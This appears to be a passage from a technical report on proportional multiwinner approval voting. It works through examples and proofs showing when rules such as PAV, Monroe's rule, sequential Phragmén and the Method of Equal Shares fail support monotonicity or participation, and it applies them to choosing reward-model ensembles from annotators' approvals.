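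Both rules do satisfy weak support monotonicity when the set of voters is fixed. When a voter adds some of the winners to their ballot, the old committee's score doesn't fall, and the score of any committee with none of those winners doesn't rise. Such a committee therefore can't overtake the old one, so at least one of the newly approved winners stays on the committee. In the 131-voter election, that candidate is c4.

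Approval voting and satisfaction approval voting satisfy even the strong version. Under both rules, a candidate's score doesn't depend on who else is elected, so a voter's approval of c3 counts the same whether or not c1 and c2 are on the committee. This independence also makes both rules disproportionate, because a majority's tenth candidate gets as much credit from each supporter as its first.

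Proportionality doesn't require the change of committee in the PAV example. The quota is 32.75 voters, and no candidate except c4 has more than 11 supporters, so either committee satisfies PJR and the stricter PJR+, before and after the voter adds names. PAV moves the seats to raise its total by a twelfth of a point, although no group has a claim to them. Dong and Peters prove more generally that if a committee satisfies PJR+ and voters then add approvals for committee members only, the committee still satisfies it. A complaint under PJR+ has to come from supporters of a candidate outside the committee. Those supporters are the same people as before, and they approve at least as many committee members as they did.

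### Monroe's rule and the size of the electorate

Monroe's rule counts satisfied voters, but the number of voters each member may represent depends on how many people vote, so a new voter can change how the existing voters count. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus show the consequence in an election with four seats and 33 voters, where each voter approves one candidate from a to d and one from e to h.

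| | e | f | g | h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| b | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| c | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| d | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 33 |

With 33 voters, one member represents nine people and the other three represent eight each. The committee {e, f, g, h} wins because it leaves only one voter with a representative they don't approve of. Candidate e has ten supporters but can represent only nine people. Two more voters then join, one after the other, and both approve only e.

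| Voters | Sizes of the four shares | Satisfied by {e, f, g, h} | Satisfied by {a, b, c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 9, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 31 |
| 34 | 9, 9, 8, 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 35 | 9, 9, 9, 8 | 32 | 33 |

The new ballots don't help e, which already had more supporters than it could represent. But they enlarge the electorate, so a second and then a third member can represent nine people. The candidates a, b and c have nine supporters each, enough to fill the extra places. After the second newcomer, {a, b, c, d} is the only winning committee.

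Monroe's rule thus fails even the weak condition when voters are added, however the tie at 34 voters is broken. If the tie goes to {a, b, c, d}, e loses its seat when the first new voter joins. Otherwise, e loses it when the second joins. Adding two blank ballots instead would have had the same effect.

The result is hard to defend as a compromise between groups. All 33 original voters approve one member of each committee, so by that measure none of them gained or lost. The two newcomers approve e but nobody on the winning committee, so keeping {e, f, g, h} would have given them a member they approve without leaving anyone else worse off. Chamberlin–Courant, which does not require equal shares, would have tied the two committees at 33 satisfied voters before the newcomers joined and preferred {e, f, g, h} by 35 to 33 afterwards.

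For the same reason, Monroe's rule isn't consistent. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* gives an example with two electorates, one of four voters and one of twelve, that each fill two seats. The committee {a, b} wins in both, though it ties with others in the smaller one. When the two electorates vote together, {x, y} beats {a, b} by 15 satisfied voters to 14. Candidate x has eight supporters, all in the electorate of twelve. It can represent only six of them there, but all eight in the combined electorate of sixteen.

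When existing voters add winners to their ballots, the number of voters stays the same. In this case, Monroe's rule satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one.

### Max-Phragmén and who carries the load

An empty ballot makes no difference under max-Phragmén, because a voter who approves nobody carries no load. The rule also satisfies both weak conditions. If a committee contains none of the winners a new voter approves, that voter can't carry any of its load, so the committee's highest load stays the same, while the old committee's highest load can't rise.

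The strong condition fails because a new voter who approves several winners can take a share of the load for any of them, and the rule assigns that share wherever it lowers the highest load most. The example by Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus has six seats and eighteen voters. Thirteen approve c1 to c5, two approve a and b, two approve only a, and one approves only b. A new voter then joins who approves a and all five c's.

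| Committee | Highest load before | Highest load after |
|---|---|---|
| a and all five c's | 5/13 ≈ 0.385 | 5/14 ≈ 0.357 |
| a, b and four c's | 2/5 = 0.400 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |

Before the newcomer arrives, a and the five c's win. Replacing a with b gives the same highest load, but leximax selects a because its four supporters carry only 1/4 each. Electing both a and b would put two units of load on five people, or 2/5 each, which is too high for that committee to win.

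The newcomer can share the load of the thirteen voters who carry the five c's or of the five who carry a and b. An extra person lowers the load per voter only slightly in the first group, but from 2/5 to 1/3 in the second, because the newcomer takes on part of a's load and so lets the voters who approve both a and b carry more of b's. One of the c's therefore loses its seat to b, whom the newcomer doesn't approve. The newcomer ends up with five approved members but would have had six by not voting. As Bullinger and colleagues point out, the example also shows that the versions of Phragmén's method that optimise over whole committees fail participation.

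The thirteen supporters of the c's fall from five approved members to four, which still meets their PJR guarantee. The three voters who approve b gain one member each, and one of them had no approved member before. So the change can be defended as a way of spreading representation, unlike the one under Monroe's rule. Still, the newcomer didn't vote for it. A low load means that many voters share the load of a committee, regardless of how many of its members each of them approves. PAV counts the approved members for every voter, and on the same ballots it elects a and the five c's both before and after the newcomer votes.

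## How can a supporter do harm when members are picked one at a time?

Because PAV can take too long to compute in a large election, organisers often fill the seats one at a time. They pick the best next member given those already seated, and never undo a pick. A developer works in much the same way when adding reward models one by one, each time choosing the model that most helps the annotators served least so far.

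Under such sequential rules, each pick depends on the earlier ones, so a new ballot that changes an early pick can change later ones too. Someone who approves two candidates can therefore cause one of them to lose, even if both would have won without that ballot.

### Three sequential rules

- Sequential PAV gives each voter a weight of 1 at the start, 1/2 once one of the voter's approved candidates has a seat, 1/3 after two, and so on. In each round, the seat goes to the candidate whose supporters have the highest total weight. This is the candidate who adds most to the committee's PAV score.
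- Sequential Phragmén pays every voter money at the same steady rate, starting from zero, and each seat costs 1. As soon as the supporters of some candidate hold 1 between them, they buy the seat and their money drops to zero. Everyone else keeps what they have.
- The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter k/n at the start, an equal share of the cost of the whole committee. A candidate is affordable if its supporters still hold at least 1 between them. They split the price equally, except that anyone who can't pay a full share pays whatever they have left. In each round, the seat goes to the affordable candidate whose highest individual payment is lowest.

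Equal Shares often runs out of affordable candidates before the committee is full. One way to fill the remaining seats is to switch to sequential Phragmén, with each voter starting from their leftover money. Cities in Poland and Switzerland use Equal Shares to choose public projects. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind) describes the method's unspent money as a significant drawback.

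An example from *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* shows how the two money-based rules differ. Eight voters fill three seats. Three voters approve c and d, two approve a and b, two approve a and c, and one approves b and d. Both rules seat c first, and its five supporters pay 1/5 each.

Under sequential Phragmén, b's three supporters have spent nothing and can afford a seat at time 1/3. Two of a's four supporters have already paid for c, so the four can't afford a seat until time 0.35, and b wins the second seat. Under Equal Shares, every voter starts with 3/8. The two supporters of a who paid for c have 0.175 left each, so they pay all of it and the other two pay 0.325 each. This is less than the 1/3 that each of b's supporters would have to pay, so a wins the second seat. Both rules then give the last seat to d.

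The three rules also differ in how proportional they are. Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR and Equal Shares satisfies EJR, but sequential PAV can violate even justified representation.

### A newcomer votes for two winners and loses one

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus give an example with four seats and nineteen voters. Seven approve a, b and d; four approve a, b and e; three approve a, c and d; and five approve a, c and e. Sequential PAV computes the following totals.

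| Round | a | b | c | d | e | Seat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 9 | a |
| 2 | | 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | b |
| 3 | | | 4 | 3.83 | 3.83 | c |
| 4 | | | | 3.33 | 3 | d |

Everyone approves a, so a wins the first seat and every voter's weight falls to 1/2. Then b wins the second seat, which lowers the weight of its eleven supporters to 1/3 each. None of them approves c, whose eight supporters still have a weight of 1/2 each, so c wins the third seat.

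A twentieth voter then joins and approves only c and d, both of whom were winning.

| Round | a | b | c | d | e | Seat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 | a |
| 2 | | 5.5 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | d |
| 3 | | 4.33 | 4 | | 4.5 | e |
| 4 | | 3.67 | 3.17 | | | b |

The newcomer doesn't approve a, so their ballot counts in full in the second round. It adds a point to both c and d, which puts d ahead of b. Each of the original nineteen voters approves exactly one of b and c, and exactly one of d and e. Seating b would therefore lower the weight of b's supporters but not c's, while seating d lowers the weight of d's supporters but not e's. By helping d win the second seat, the newcomer makes e the strongest candidate for the third, so c is not elected.

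The newcomer has one approved member on the committee but would have had two by not voting. The three earlier voters who also approve both c and d fall from three approved members to two. The four who approve a, b and e rise from two to three.

The PAV totals for the same ballots, computed here and not taken from the paper, move the other way.

| Committee | PAV score before | PAV score after |
|---|---|---|
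| a, b, d, e | 32.17 | 33.17 |
| a, b, c, d | 31.83 | 33.33 |

No other committee scores as high as these two at either stage. PAV therefore leaves c out at first and elects it once the newcomer votes, whereas sequential PAV elects c at first and then drops it. The sequential committee falls short of the best score by 1/3 of a point before the newcomer joins and by 1/6 afterwards. The two inequalities that protect newcomers under PAV imply that a newcomer can lose at most the sum of these shortfalls, and here the newcomer loses exactly that sum, half a point.

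Sequential PAV always achieves at least 63% of the best possible PAV score. This guarantee is useful for the electorate as a whole but does little for a single voter, because in a large election the permitted shortfall is far bigger than anything one voter can contribute to the total score.

Sequential Phragmén picks the same candidates in the same order as sequential PAV, before and after the newcomer votes. Under Equal Shares, b and d tie for the second seat once the newcomer has voted, and c loses its seat if d wins the tie. A candidate can also lose its seat without a new voter. Suppose the twentieth voter had been there from the start and had approved only f, a candidate with no chance of winning. If that voter then added c and d to the ballot, c would lose its seat under sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén. Both rules therefore fail strong support monotonicity, with added voters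 and with fixed voters.

### Almost every sequential rule has this problem

Bullinger and colleagues prove that a sequential rule fails participation for every committee of three or more seats if it meets three conditions:

- It is standard, meaning that the first seat goes to the candidate with the most approvals.
- It is continuous. If there are enough copies of one electorate, a few extra ballots can break a tie over the next pick but can't bring in a candidate who wasn't part of the tie.
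- It is concurring, which roughly means that between two equally popular candidates, it passes over the one whose supporters already have more of what they want.

The exact version of the last condition applies only when no ballot names more than two candidates and all candidates have the same number of approvals, which is at most n/k. If one unseated candidate shares at least as many ballots with each seated member as another unseated candidate does, and more with at least one member, the first candidate can't be picked next.

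Suppose four voters cast the ballots {a, b}, {b, c}, {a} and {c}, and c already has a seat. Both a and b have two supporters, but one of b's supporters is already represented by c, so a concurring rule picks a. Any rule designed to spread representation will tend to do this. Ordinary approval voting doesn't, and it satisfies participation along with the other two conditions.

An invented election with three seats and seventeen voters shows how the problem arises.

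| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 3 | p, s |
| 1 | p, q |
| 3 | r, s |
| 4 | q, r |
| 3 | p |
| 1 | q |
| 2 | s |

Sequential PAV gives the first seat to s, which has eight approvals. The second seat goes to q, which scores 6 against 5.5 each for p and r because none of q's supporters approve s. In the last round, p scores 5 and r scores 3.5, so the committee is {p, q, s}.

Two newcomers join and approve p and q. With nine approvals, p takes the first seat from s. Several supporters of q and s now have an approved member, while r shares no supporters with p, so r wins the second seat by 7 to 6.5. The last seat goes to s, which beats q by 5 to 4.5. The committee is now {p, r, s}, so the newcomers' votes have removed q, a candidate they approved, and the earlier voter who approved p and q has also lost q.

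Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares elect the same two committees. Under PAV, {p, q, s} and {p, r, s} tie at 19 points before the newcomers arrive. With the newcomers' ballots added, {p, q, s} wins by 22 points to 21.

For the general proof, Bullinger and colleagues use two slates, A and B, of k − 1 candidates each. They arrange the overlaps between ballots so that if a certain candidate *a* from A wins the first seat, the rest of the committee is B, and if a certain candidate *b* from B wins it, the rest is A. A voter who approves all of A can lift *a* into a tie with *b* for the first seat. If *a* wins the tie, the voter gets one approved member. If the voter had stayed home, *b* would have won the first seat and the voter would have had k − 1 approved members. In a committee of ten, that is one approved member instead of nine.

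The loss in the proof depends on how the tie breaks, but a loss can also occur without a tie, as it does in the seventeen-voter election with two identical newcomers. A similar construction with two newcomers works for larger committees.

The theorem covers sequential Phragmén, Equal Shares and the sequential version of every Thiele rule except approval voting. A Thiele rule, such as PAV or Chamberlin–Courant, gives each voter a score based only on how many committee members they approve, where each additional approved member adds no more to the score than the one before.

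Some sequential rules do satisfy participation. Under satisfaction approval voting, each ballot gives a candidate the same support whoever already has a seat, so filling the seats one at a time gives the same result as filling them all at once. Bullinger and colleagues say a modified version of their proof shows that if a sequential scoring rule gives a voter some points for any approved member and satisfies participation, a ballot's support for a candidate can depend only on how many names are on the ballot. Such rules, including approval voting, are not proportional.

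### Removing candidates instead of adding them

Thiele also proposed reverse sequential PAV, which starts with every candidate on the committee and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the PAV score least, until k candidates remain.

*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* proves that this version does satisfy strong support monotonicity with added voters. Suppose a new voter approves only candidates who would win anyway. In every round, each winner contributes at least as much to the score as before, and each losing candidate contributes the same. The rule therefore removes the same losing candidates in the same order.

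The guarantee applies only to ballots made up entirely of winners, so annotators who also approve some losing reward models can still get a better result by not voting. Bullinger and colleagues note that they can adapt their proof to reverse sequential rules, so those rules fail participation as well.

A rule that starts with every candidate on the committee and removes them one at a time can also eliminate the most popular candidate first, even if there is only one seat to fill. In one example in the book, candidate a has five approvals and each of its three rivals has four. Most of a's supporters also approve two other candidates, so removing a while all four are on the committee lowers the score by only 1.83 points. Removing any of the others would lower it by at least 2, so the rule removes a first.

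### The first approved member is safe

The newcomer in the nineteen-voter example lost c but kept d. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus prove that sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén satisfy weak support monotonicity, both when voters are added and when the set of voters is fixed.

Suppose a voter adds support for a set G of winners. Until one of them gets a seat, nothing changes for candidates outside G. In the round where the first member of G originally won a seat, that candidate is at least as strong as before, and its rivals outside G are no stronger. So some member of G wins a seat in that round or earlier.

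The fixed-voter case needs an extra step for sequential Phragmén, because an existing voter may already carry load from other members. The load at which each new member wins its seat never falls from one round to the next, so no voter carries more load than the next winner's supporters will. Adding a supporter to a candidate in G therefore can't raise the load needed to seat that candidate. Phragmén's rejected method of splitting each load equally lacks this property, which is how B could lose its seat by gaining twenty approvals.

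Bullinger and colleagues prove a related guarantee that also covers newcomers who approve losing candidates. Under sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén, a voter who approves no one on the final committee couldn't have gained by abstaining. None of that voter's candidates won a round, and removing the ballot would only have weakened them.

Sequential PAV also protects a voter who approves every member of the committee that would be elected without their ballot. In each round, the ballot adds the same amount to every approved candidate not yet elected, so the same candidates win in the same order. With two seats, these guarantees rule out any loss, because a voter who would have had two approved members keeps both, and a voter who would have had one still has at least one. Harm under sequential PAV therefore requires at least three seats.

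Under sequential PAV or sequential Phragmén, voting can't leave an annotator with no acceptable reward model if they would have had one by abstaining. This guarantee is enough if each user picks one model, but not if the system draws models at random.

### Equal Shares can fail a voter completely

Equal Shares doesn't protect even the first approved member. Bullinger and colleagues show this with five seats and 51 voters.

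| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 20 | x1, x2, x3 |
| 10 | y1, y2 |
| 10 | y1, y2, z |
| 9 | z, c |
| 2 | c |

Suppose one of the two voters who approve only c stays at home. The other 50 voters start with 1/10 each. The twenty supporters of the x candidates can buy exactly two seats, each paying 1/20 per seat, and so can the twenty supporters of the y candidates. The voters who approve y1 and y2 then have no money left for z, and z's nine other supporters have only 0.9 between them. The last seat goes to c, whose ten supporters have exactly the 1 it costs.

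If the missing voter takes part, each voter starts with 5/51, or about 0.098. With this slightly smaller budget, neither the x group nor the y group can buy a second seat. Ten of the y voters therefore still have money for z, and they buy it a seat together with the nine voters who approve z and c. Those nine voters then have too little left to help buy c. Sequential Phragmén fills the last two seats with another x and another y. The y supporters have less money left than c's supporters, but there are twenty of them and only eleven supporters of c, so they collect the rest of the price sooner.

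The extra voter approves only c, so by voting they lose their only approved member. A blank ballot would also have made c lose its seat, because it reduces everyone's starting money in the same way. Monroe's rule has a similar weakness because it also depends on the number of voters per seat.

*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* confirms that Equal Shares fails monotonicity for a single candidate when voters are added, even if the rule leaves the remaining seats empty once no candidate is affordable. With a fixed set of voters, each voter's starting money stays the same, and a winning candidate that gains an approval keeps its seat. But if a voter starts approving several winners at once, one of them may lose its seat.

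A rule with a stronger guarantee of proportionality can therefore protect a new annotator less. Equal Shares satisfies EJR and sequential Phragmén doesn't, but of the two, only sequential Phragmén ensures that a voter can't lose their only approved member by taking part.

### Nested groups of supporters are safe

These failures occur only when some candidates' groups of supporters partly overlap. This never happens in a laminar profile, where for any two candidates, either no voter approves both or everyone who approves one also approves the other. Bullinger and colleagues prove that sequential Thiele rules, sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares all satisfy participation on such profiles.

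The candidates in a laminar profile form a tree, with broadly supported candidates above those approved by only some of the same voters. The rules can always seat a candidate before any of those below it. A new voter can move their own candidates earlier in the order but can't otherwise change the course of the selection. The newcomer did change it in the nineteen-voter example, where the profile isn't laminar because seven voters approved both b and d, four approved b without d, and three approved d without b.

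The developer's two camps form a laminar profile if each camp approves exactly the reward models that suit it. In that case, none of these rules can reduce the cautious camp from two models to one when fifteen more cautious annotators join. The profile is also laminar if everyone approves a general-purpose model and each camp also approves its own favourites.

This pattern is easy to break, however. Suppose one reward model favours caution and another favours short answers. Some annotators will probably accept both, while others accept only one. When approvals partly overlap like this, participation can fail, but it doesn't always.

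### Can voters tell that they should stay away?

Even a voter who knows every other ballot may struggle to work out whether abstaining would help. Bullinger and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for sequential Phragmén, Equal Shares and every sequential Thiele rule except approval voting.

Their proof for sequential PAV encodes a known hard network problem, finding a given number of points with no two directly connected. Each point becomes a candidate, and because of ties, the rule can elect these candidates in many different orders. Four more candidates form a small election in which a particular voter may gain by abstaining. The voter gains only if one of the possible orders begins with such a set of unconnected points, so checking whether abstaining helps means solving the network problem.

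The difficulty comes from ties. Bullinger and colleagues count a committee as a winner if any tie-breaking order could produce it, and there may be far too many orders to check. They note that all their results except the hardness results still hold with a fixed tie-breaking order.

An organiser who fixes the order in advance can therefore check for harm quickly by running the rule once with a ballot and once without it. A developer who holds all the annotators' ballots can run this check on each ballot. Individual annotators usually can't, since they don't see how the others voted.

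## Is proportional justified representation incompatible with support monotonicity?

PJR is compatible with support monotonicity. Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR and can unseat a winner because a new voter approves it along with another winner, but PAV also satisfies PJR and never does this. The incompatibilities that Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus report between support monotonicity and PJR are failures of particular rules to satisfy both. The only standard of representation they prove no rule can combine with support monotonicity is perfect representation.

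### Which combinations are possible?

The table gives the strongest version of support monotonicity that they found to be compatible with each standard.

| Standard | Added voters | Fixed voters |
|---|---|---|
| JR | strong | weak (strong unresolved) |
| PJR | strong | weak (strong unresolved) |
| EJR | strong | weak (strong unresolved) |
| Perfect representation | weak (strong impossible) | weak (strong unresolved) |

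The first three rows follow from PAV, which satisfies EJR and therefore also PJR and JR. The weak entries in the last row follow from max-Phragmén. PAV is NP-hard to compute, and Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus left open whether any fast rule satisfies both PJR and the strong condition for added voters.

Every rule they examined that satisfies PJR fails the strong condition when the set of voters is fixed. They couldn't show that every rule satisfying PJR must fail it, and no one appears to have published an answer by November 2026. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) proves that a form of monotonicity conflicts with conditions related to proportionality, but only for methods that explain an already chosen committee by assigning a budget to each voter.

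An answer could come soon, because researchers in this field now use AI to write proofs. ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the initial proof of one theorem in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), and ChatGPT generated many of the proofs in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026). In both papers, voters rank the candidates.

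In *Candidate Monotonicity and Proportionality for Lotteries and Non-Resolute Rules*, Jannik Peters (2024) writes that nobody knew whether a rule for ranked ballots could satisfy the usual proportionality condition and also let a winner who moves up a ballot keep their seat. He shows that a lottery over proportional committees can be monotone. With approval ballots, sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR and lets a single winner who gains support keep their seat, so only the case where several winners gain support is difficult.

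### Why perfect representation does conflict

Perfect representation requires that the voters can be divided into equal blocks, each with its own committee member whom everyone in the block approves. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus's proof starts with twelve voters electing a three-member committee, then adds three more voters.

| Voters | Approve | Represented by, before | Represented by, after |
|---|---|---|---|
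| 2 | c1, c4 | c1 | c4 |
| 2 | c1, c5 | c1 | c5 |
| 3 | c2, c4 | c2 | c4 |
| 1 | c2, c5 | c2 | c5 |
| 2 | c3, c5 | c3 | c5 |
| 2 | c3 | c3 | c3 |
| 3 (new) | c1, c3 | | c3 |

With twelve voters, each block has four people. Two voters approve only c3, so c3 must be elected, and its four supporters must form its block. This leaves c5 with three supporters, too few for a block, so the other two members must come from c1, c2 and c4. If c4 were one of them, either the voter who approves c2 and c5 or the two who approve c1 and c5 would have no representative. So the only possible committee is {c1, c2, c3}.

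With fifteen voters, each block has five voters. Only four voters approve c2, so it can no longer be elected. Three of those four then need c4 and the fourth needs c5, while c3 is still the only choice for two voters, so the committee has to be {c3, c4, c5}.

The newcomers approved two winners, c1 and c3, but c1 has lost its seat. Strong support monotonicity would have kept both on the committee after each newcomer joined, and so after all three. Therefore no rule can satisfy both perfect representation and strong support monotonicity, whatever it does with thirteen or fourteen voters, when perfect representation doesn't apply. The example doesn't violate weak support monotonicity, because c3 stays.

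The loss is hard to justify to the newcomers. c1 and c3 are now the most popular candidates, with seven approvals each. Keeping {c1, c2, c3} would give every voter at least one approved member and each newcomer two. Perfect representation rules it out only because c2 is one supporter short of a full block.

According to totals computed for this report, PAV moves in the opposite direction on these ballots, and c1 gains a seat when the newcomers join. Before they join, PAV elects {c3, c4, c5} with 13 points, against 12 for {c1, c2, c3}. Afterward, {c1, c2, c3} and {c1, c3, c4} tie for first with 16.5 points, and {c3, c4, c5} has 16.

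Chamberlin–Courant satisfies the strong condition for added voters, but it provides perfect representation only if the organiser breaks ties in favour of committees that do. This tie-breaking can violate the strong condition, so the rule is consistent with the theorem. Here {c1, c2, c3} and {c3, c4, c5} tie both before and after the newcomers join, because each gives every voter an approved member. The tie-break picks the first committee before they join and the second afterwards, so c1 loses its seat.

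The proof doesn't work when the set of voters is fixed. If an existing voter adds some winners to their ballot, the old blocks remain valid, so the old committee still provides perfect representation. It is an open question whether any rule can always satisfy both perfect representation and the strong condition for a fixed set of voters.

### What about strategic voting?

Proportionality does conflict with strategyproofness, which sounds similar to support monotonicity. Under PAV, a voter can sometimes gain by leaving popular candidates off the ballot. Suppose there are three seats, three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. PAV elects a, b and c. If one of the two voters who like d approves only d, PAV elects a, b and d, and that voter gets all three candidates they like.

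Dominik Peters (2018), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that every proportional rule has this problem. The theorem covers committees of three or more, elections with more candidates than seats, and electorates that divide evenly by the number of seats. No rule that always picks a single committee can then meet three conditions:

- Proportionality applies only when voters split into parties whose ballots don't overlap. If n/k or more voters approve the same single candidate and nobody else, that candidate must be elected.
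- Strategyproofness means that no voter can keep all their approved members and gain another by dropping names from an honest ballot.
- Weak efficiency means that a candidate whom nobody approves can't win if enough other candidates have support to fill the committee. Peters added this condition in 2020 to repair a gap in the original proof.

Peters encoded the smallest case as a logic problem, and a computer program showed that it had no solution. He then extended the result by hand to larger elections. But for some small electorates that don't divide evenly, the program found rules that work. If a group slightly smaller than n/k already deserves a seat, the impossibility holds for every electorate of at least k² voters.

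In *Analysing Irresolute Multiwinner Voting Rules with Approval Ballots via SAT Solving*, Kluiving, de Vries and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that allow ties. They replace weak efficiency with Pareto efficiency, which forbids a committee if another is better for some voters and worse for none. Their short proof for the smallest case uses three voters, three seats and four candidates, so a single voter is a large enough group to deserve a seat.

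| Situation | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | c, d | a, c, d | b, c, d | c, d and either a or b |
| Voter 2 drops c and d | c, d | a | b, c, d | a, c, d |
| Voter 3 drops c and d | c, d | a, c, d | b | b, c, d |

Pareto efficiency requires c and d to win in all three situations. Voter 2 can secure a by approving only a, and voter 3 can secure b by approving only b. The proportionality condition doesn't cover these ballots directly, because some of them overlap, but strategyproofness extends it to them. If b, c and d win under the honest ballots, voter 2 gains by dropping c and d. If a, c and d win, voter 3 gains by doing the same. If there is a tie, either voter can gain this way, because a third approved member who was only a possible winner becomes a certain one.

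This argument doesn't rule out support monotonicity. Suppose voter 2 starts by approving only a, then adds c and d, who are both already winning, and the committee changes from {a, c, d} to {b, c, d}. The voter loses a, but c and d, the two candidates who gained support, both stay, so the change satisfies even the strong condition. Support monotonicity doesn't require a to stay, because the voter already approved a.

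Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus note that neither strategyproofness nor support monotonicity implies the other. Strategyproofness allows a newly approved candidate to lose if another candidate on the same ballot wins instead, while support monotonicity doesn't. They suggest using the same kind of computer search to settle the unresolved cases.

### PJR can reject a committee that voters like more

A separate question is whether PJR itself responds sensibly to added support. Dong and Peters treat each standard of proportionality as a test that a committee passes or fails. They call the test monotone if a passing committee still passes when voters approve more of its members and change nothing else.

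PJR and EJR both fail this requirement. In the earlier example with four voters and six seats, the committee contains c1 and c3 but not c2. Once voter 2 also approves c3, voters 1 and 2 both approve all three candidates, so PJR guarantees them three seats. The committee then fails PJR because it leaves out c2.

Even so, a rule satisfying PJR doesn't have to take anything away from them. After the change, PJR requires the committee to contain c1, c2 and c3, since these are the only candidates that either voter approves. So c3 keeps its seat, c2 gains one, and one of the other members has to leave. In this example, the change that breaks monotonicity also forces the rule to give the group more representation.

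A new voter who approves only committee members can't make the committee fail PJR. This follows directly from the definitions:

- If a group includes the newcomer, every candidate its members have in common is on the newcomer's ballot and so already on the committee. A group with ℓ common candidates therefore has ℓ members whom everyone in it approves.
- If a group doesn't include the newcomer, its ballots are the same as before. The larger electorate raises the number of voters it needs per seat, so its claim can't grow.

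The same argument works for EJR. The existing voter in the example could cause a problem only because they already approved c2, an unelected candidate.

Perfect representation behaves in the opposite way. A committee that provides it will still provide it if existing voters approve more of the committee's members, but may no longer do so if new voters join who approve only those members, as in the fifteen-voter election.

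The argument about newcomers shows that PJR always allows the old committee to stay, but not that some rule will always keep it. Two different elections can lead to the same final ballots, and a rule must then choose between their winning committees. PAV resolves such conflicts by comparing total scores.

### PJR+ and EJR+

Brill and Peters (2023) proposed PJR+ and EJR+, which strengthen PJR and EJR, in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*. Both protect every group of at least ℓn/k voters who all approve the same unelected candidate. PJR+ requires that the group's members together approve at least ℓ committee members, while EJR+ requires that at least one of them approve ℓ or more.

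In the four-voter example, the committee already violates PJR+ before voter 2 approves c3. Two of the voters approve the unelected c2 and form a large enough group for three seats, but the only committee members either of them approves are c1 and c3. The committee still violates PJR+ after voter 2 approves c3.

EJR+ is monotone for the same reason as PJR+. A violation of either axiom requires a group of voters who all approve the same unelected candidate, and extra approvals for committee members never create such a violation.

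For a developer, this makes PJR+ a more stable test of an ensemble than PJR. An ensemble that passes PJR+ still passes if an annotator approves another of its reward models. But lowering the approval threshold may also add approvals for models outside the ensemble, and those can create a new violation of PJR+.

The stricter standards are still compatible with strong protection for newcomers, because PAV also satisfies EJR+. Suppose a PAV committee violates EJR+. Then at least ℓn/k voters all approve some unelected candidate c, and each of them approves fewer than ℓ committee members. Adding c would raise the PAV score by at least 1/ℓ for each of these voters, or at least n/k in total.

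In the enlarged committee of k + 1 members, a voter who approves j members loses 1/j of a point if any one of those j leaves. These losses add up to one point per voter who approves any member, so at most n points overall. Since c accounts for at least n/k of them, the other k members together account for at most n − n/k, and removing one of them must lower the score by less than n/k. Replacing that member with c would therefore raise the PAV score, which is impossible if the committee already has the highest score.

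Dong and Peters also show that PJR+ is the weakest standard that meets four conditions:

- When voters split into parties without overlap, each party gets at least its proportional share of seats, rounded down, if it has enough candidates.
- Removing unelected candidates from the election can't make an acceptable committee unacceptable.
- A committee stays acceptable if a voter cuts their ballot down to committee members they already approved.
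- The standard is monotone.

Any standard that meets all four conditions rejects every committee that PJR+ rejects. The proof turns a violation of PJR+ into an election between separate parties. Suppose four voters elect a committee of c1, c2, c3 and c4. Voters 1 and 2 both approve d, who is not elected. Voter 1 also approves c1, but neither voter approves any other committee member. These two voters are half of the electorate, so PJR+ requires the committee to include at least two candidates approved by one or both of them. It includes only c1, so PJR+ rejects it.

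Suppose that some other standard accepts this committee and meets the four conditions. It must still accept the committee after the following changes:

1. Remove every unelected candidate except d.
2. Let voter 2 approve c1, so that voters 1 and 2 both approve exactly c1 and d.
3. Let voters 3 and 4 approve all four committee members, and then cut their ballots down to c2, c3 and c4.

The voters now form two parties of equal size. Each deserves two seats, but the party that approves c1 and d has only one, so the committee fails the standard.

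PJR meets the other three conditions but, unlike PJR+, is not monotone. Dong and Peters prove that any monotone standard at least as strict as PJR must also be at least as strict as PJR+. If we also require the standard to depend only on how many committee members each voter approves, the weakest possible standard is EJR+.

These results do not rule out standards stricter than PJR+. Dong and Peters show that PJR+ is the only monotone standard that also meets the following conditions. Whether a group has a valid complaint must depend only on its own ballots and the size of the electorate. The group's members must all approve an unelected candidate, and their complaint must remain valid if they copy approvals from one another. When voters form separate parties, the standard must accept exactly the committees that give each party its rounded-down share.

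The requirement of a shared unelected candidate is the most debatable of these, since a group might reasonably want several new committee members who each appeal to different voters in the group. Dong and Peters acknowledge that this requirement excludes several established standards.

### What remains difficult with fixed voters

PJR+ also helps narrow the unresolved question about PJR and the strong condition for fixed voters. Suppose a rule returns every committee satisfying PJR+ as a tied winner. If an existing voter adds candidates to their ballot, any winning committee that contains all of them still satisfies PJR+ and so remains a winner. The rule therefore meets half of the strong condition, the part about candidates who share at least one winning committee.

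The other half requires that candidates who are certain to win, meaning that every tied committee contains all of them, remain certain to win after they gain support. This rule fails that requirement in an example constructed here with eight voters and four seats.

| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 2 | a |
| 1 | b |
| 1 | b, x |
| 1 | b, y |
| 1 | b, z |
| 2 | c |

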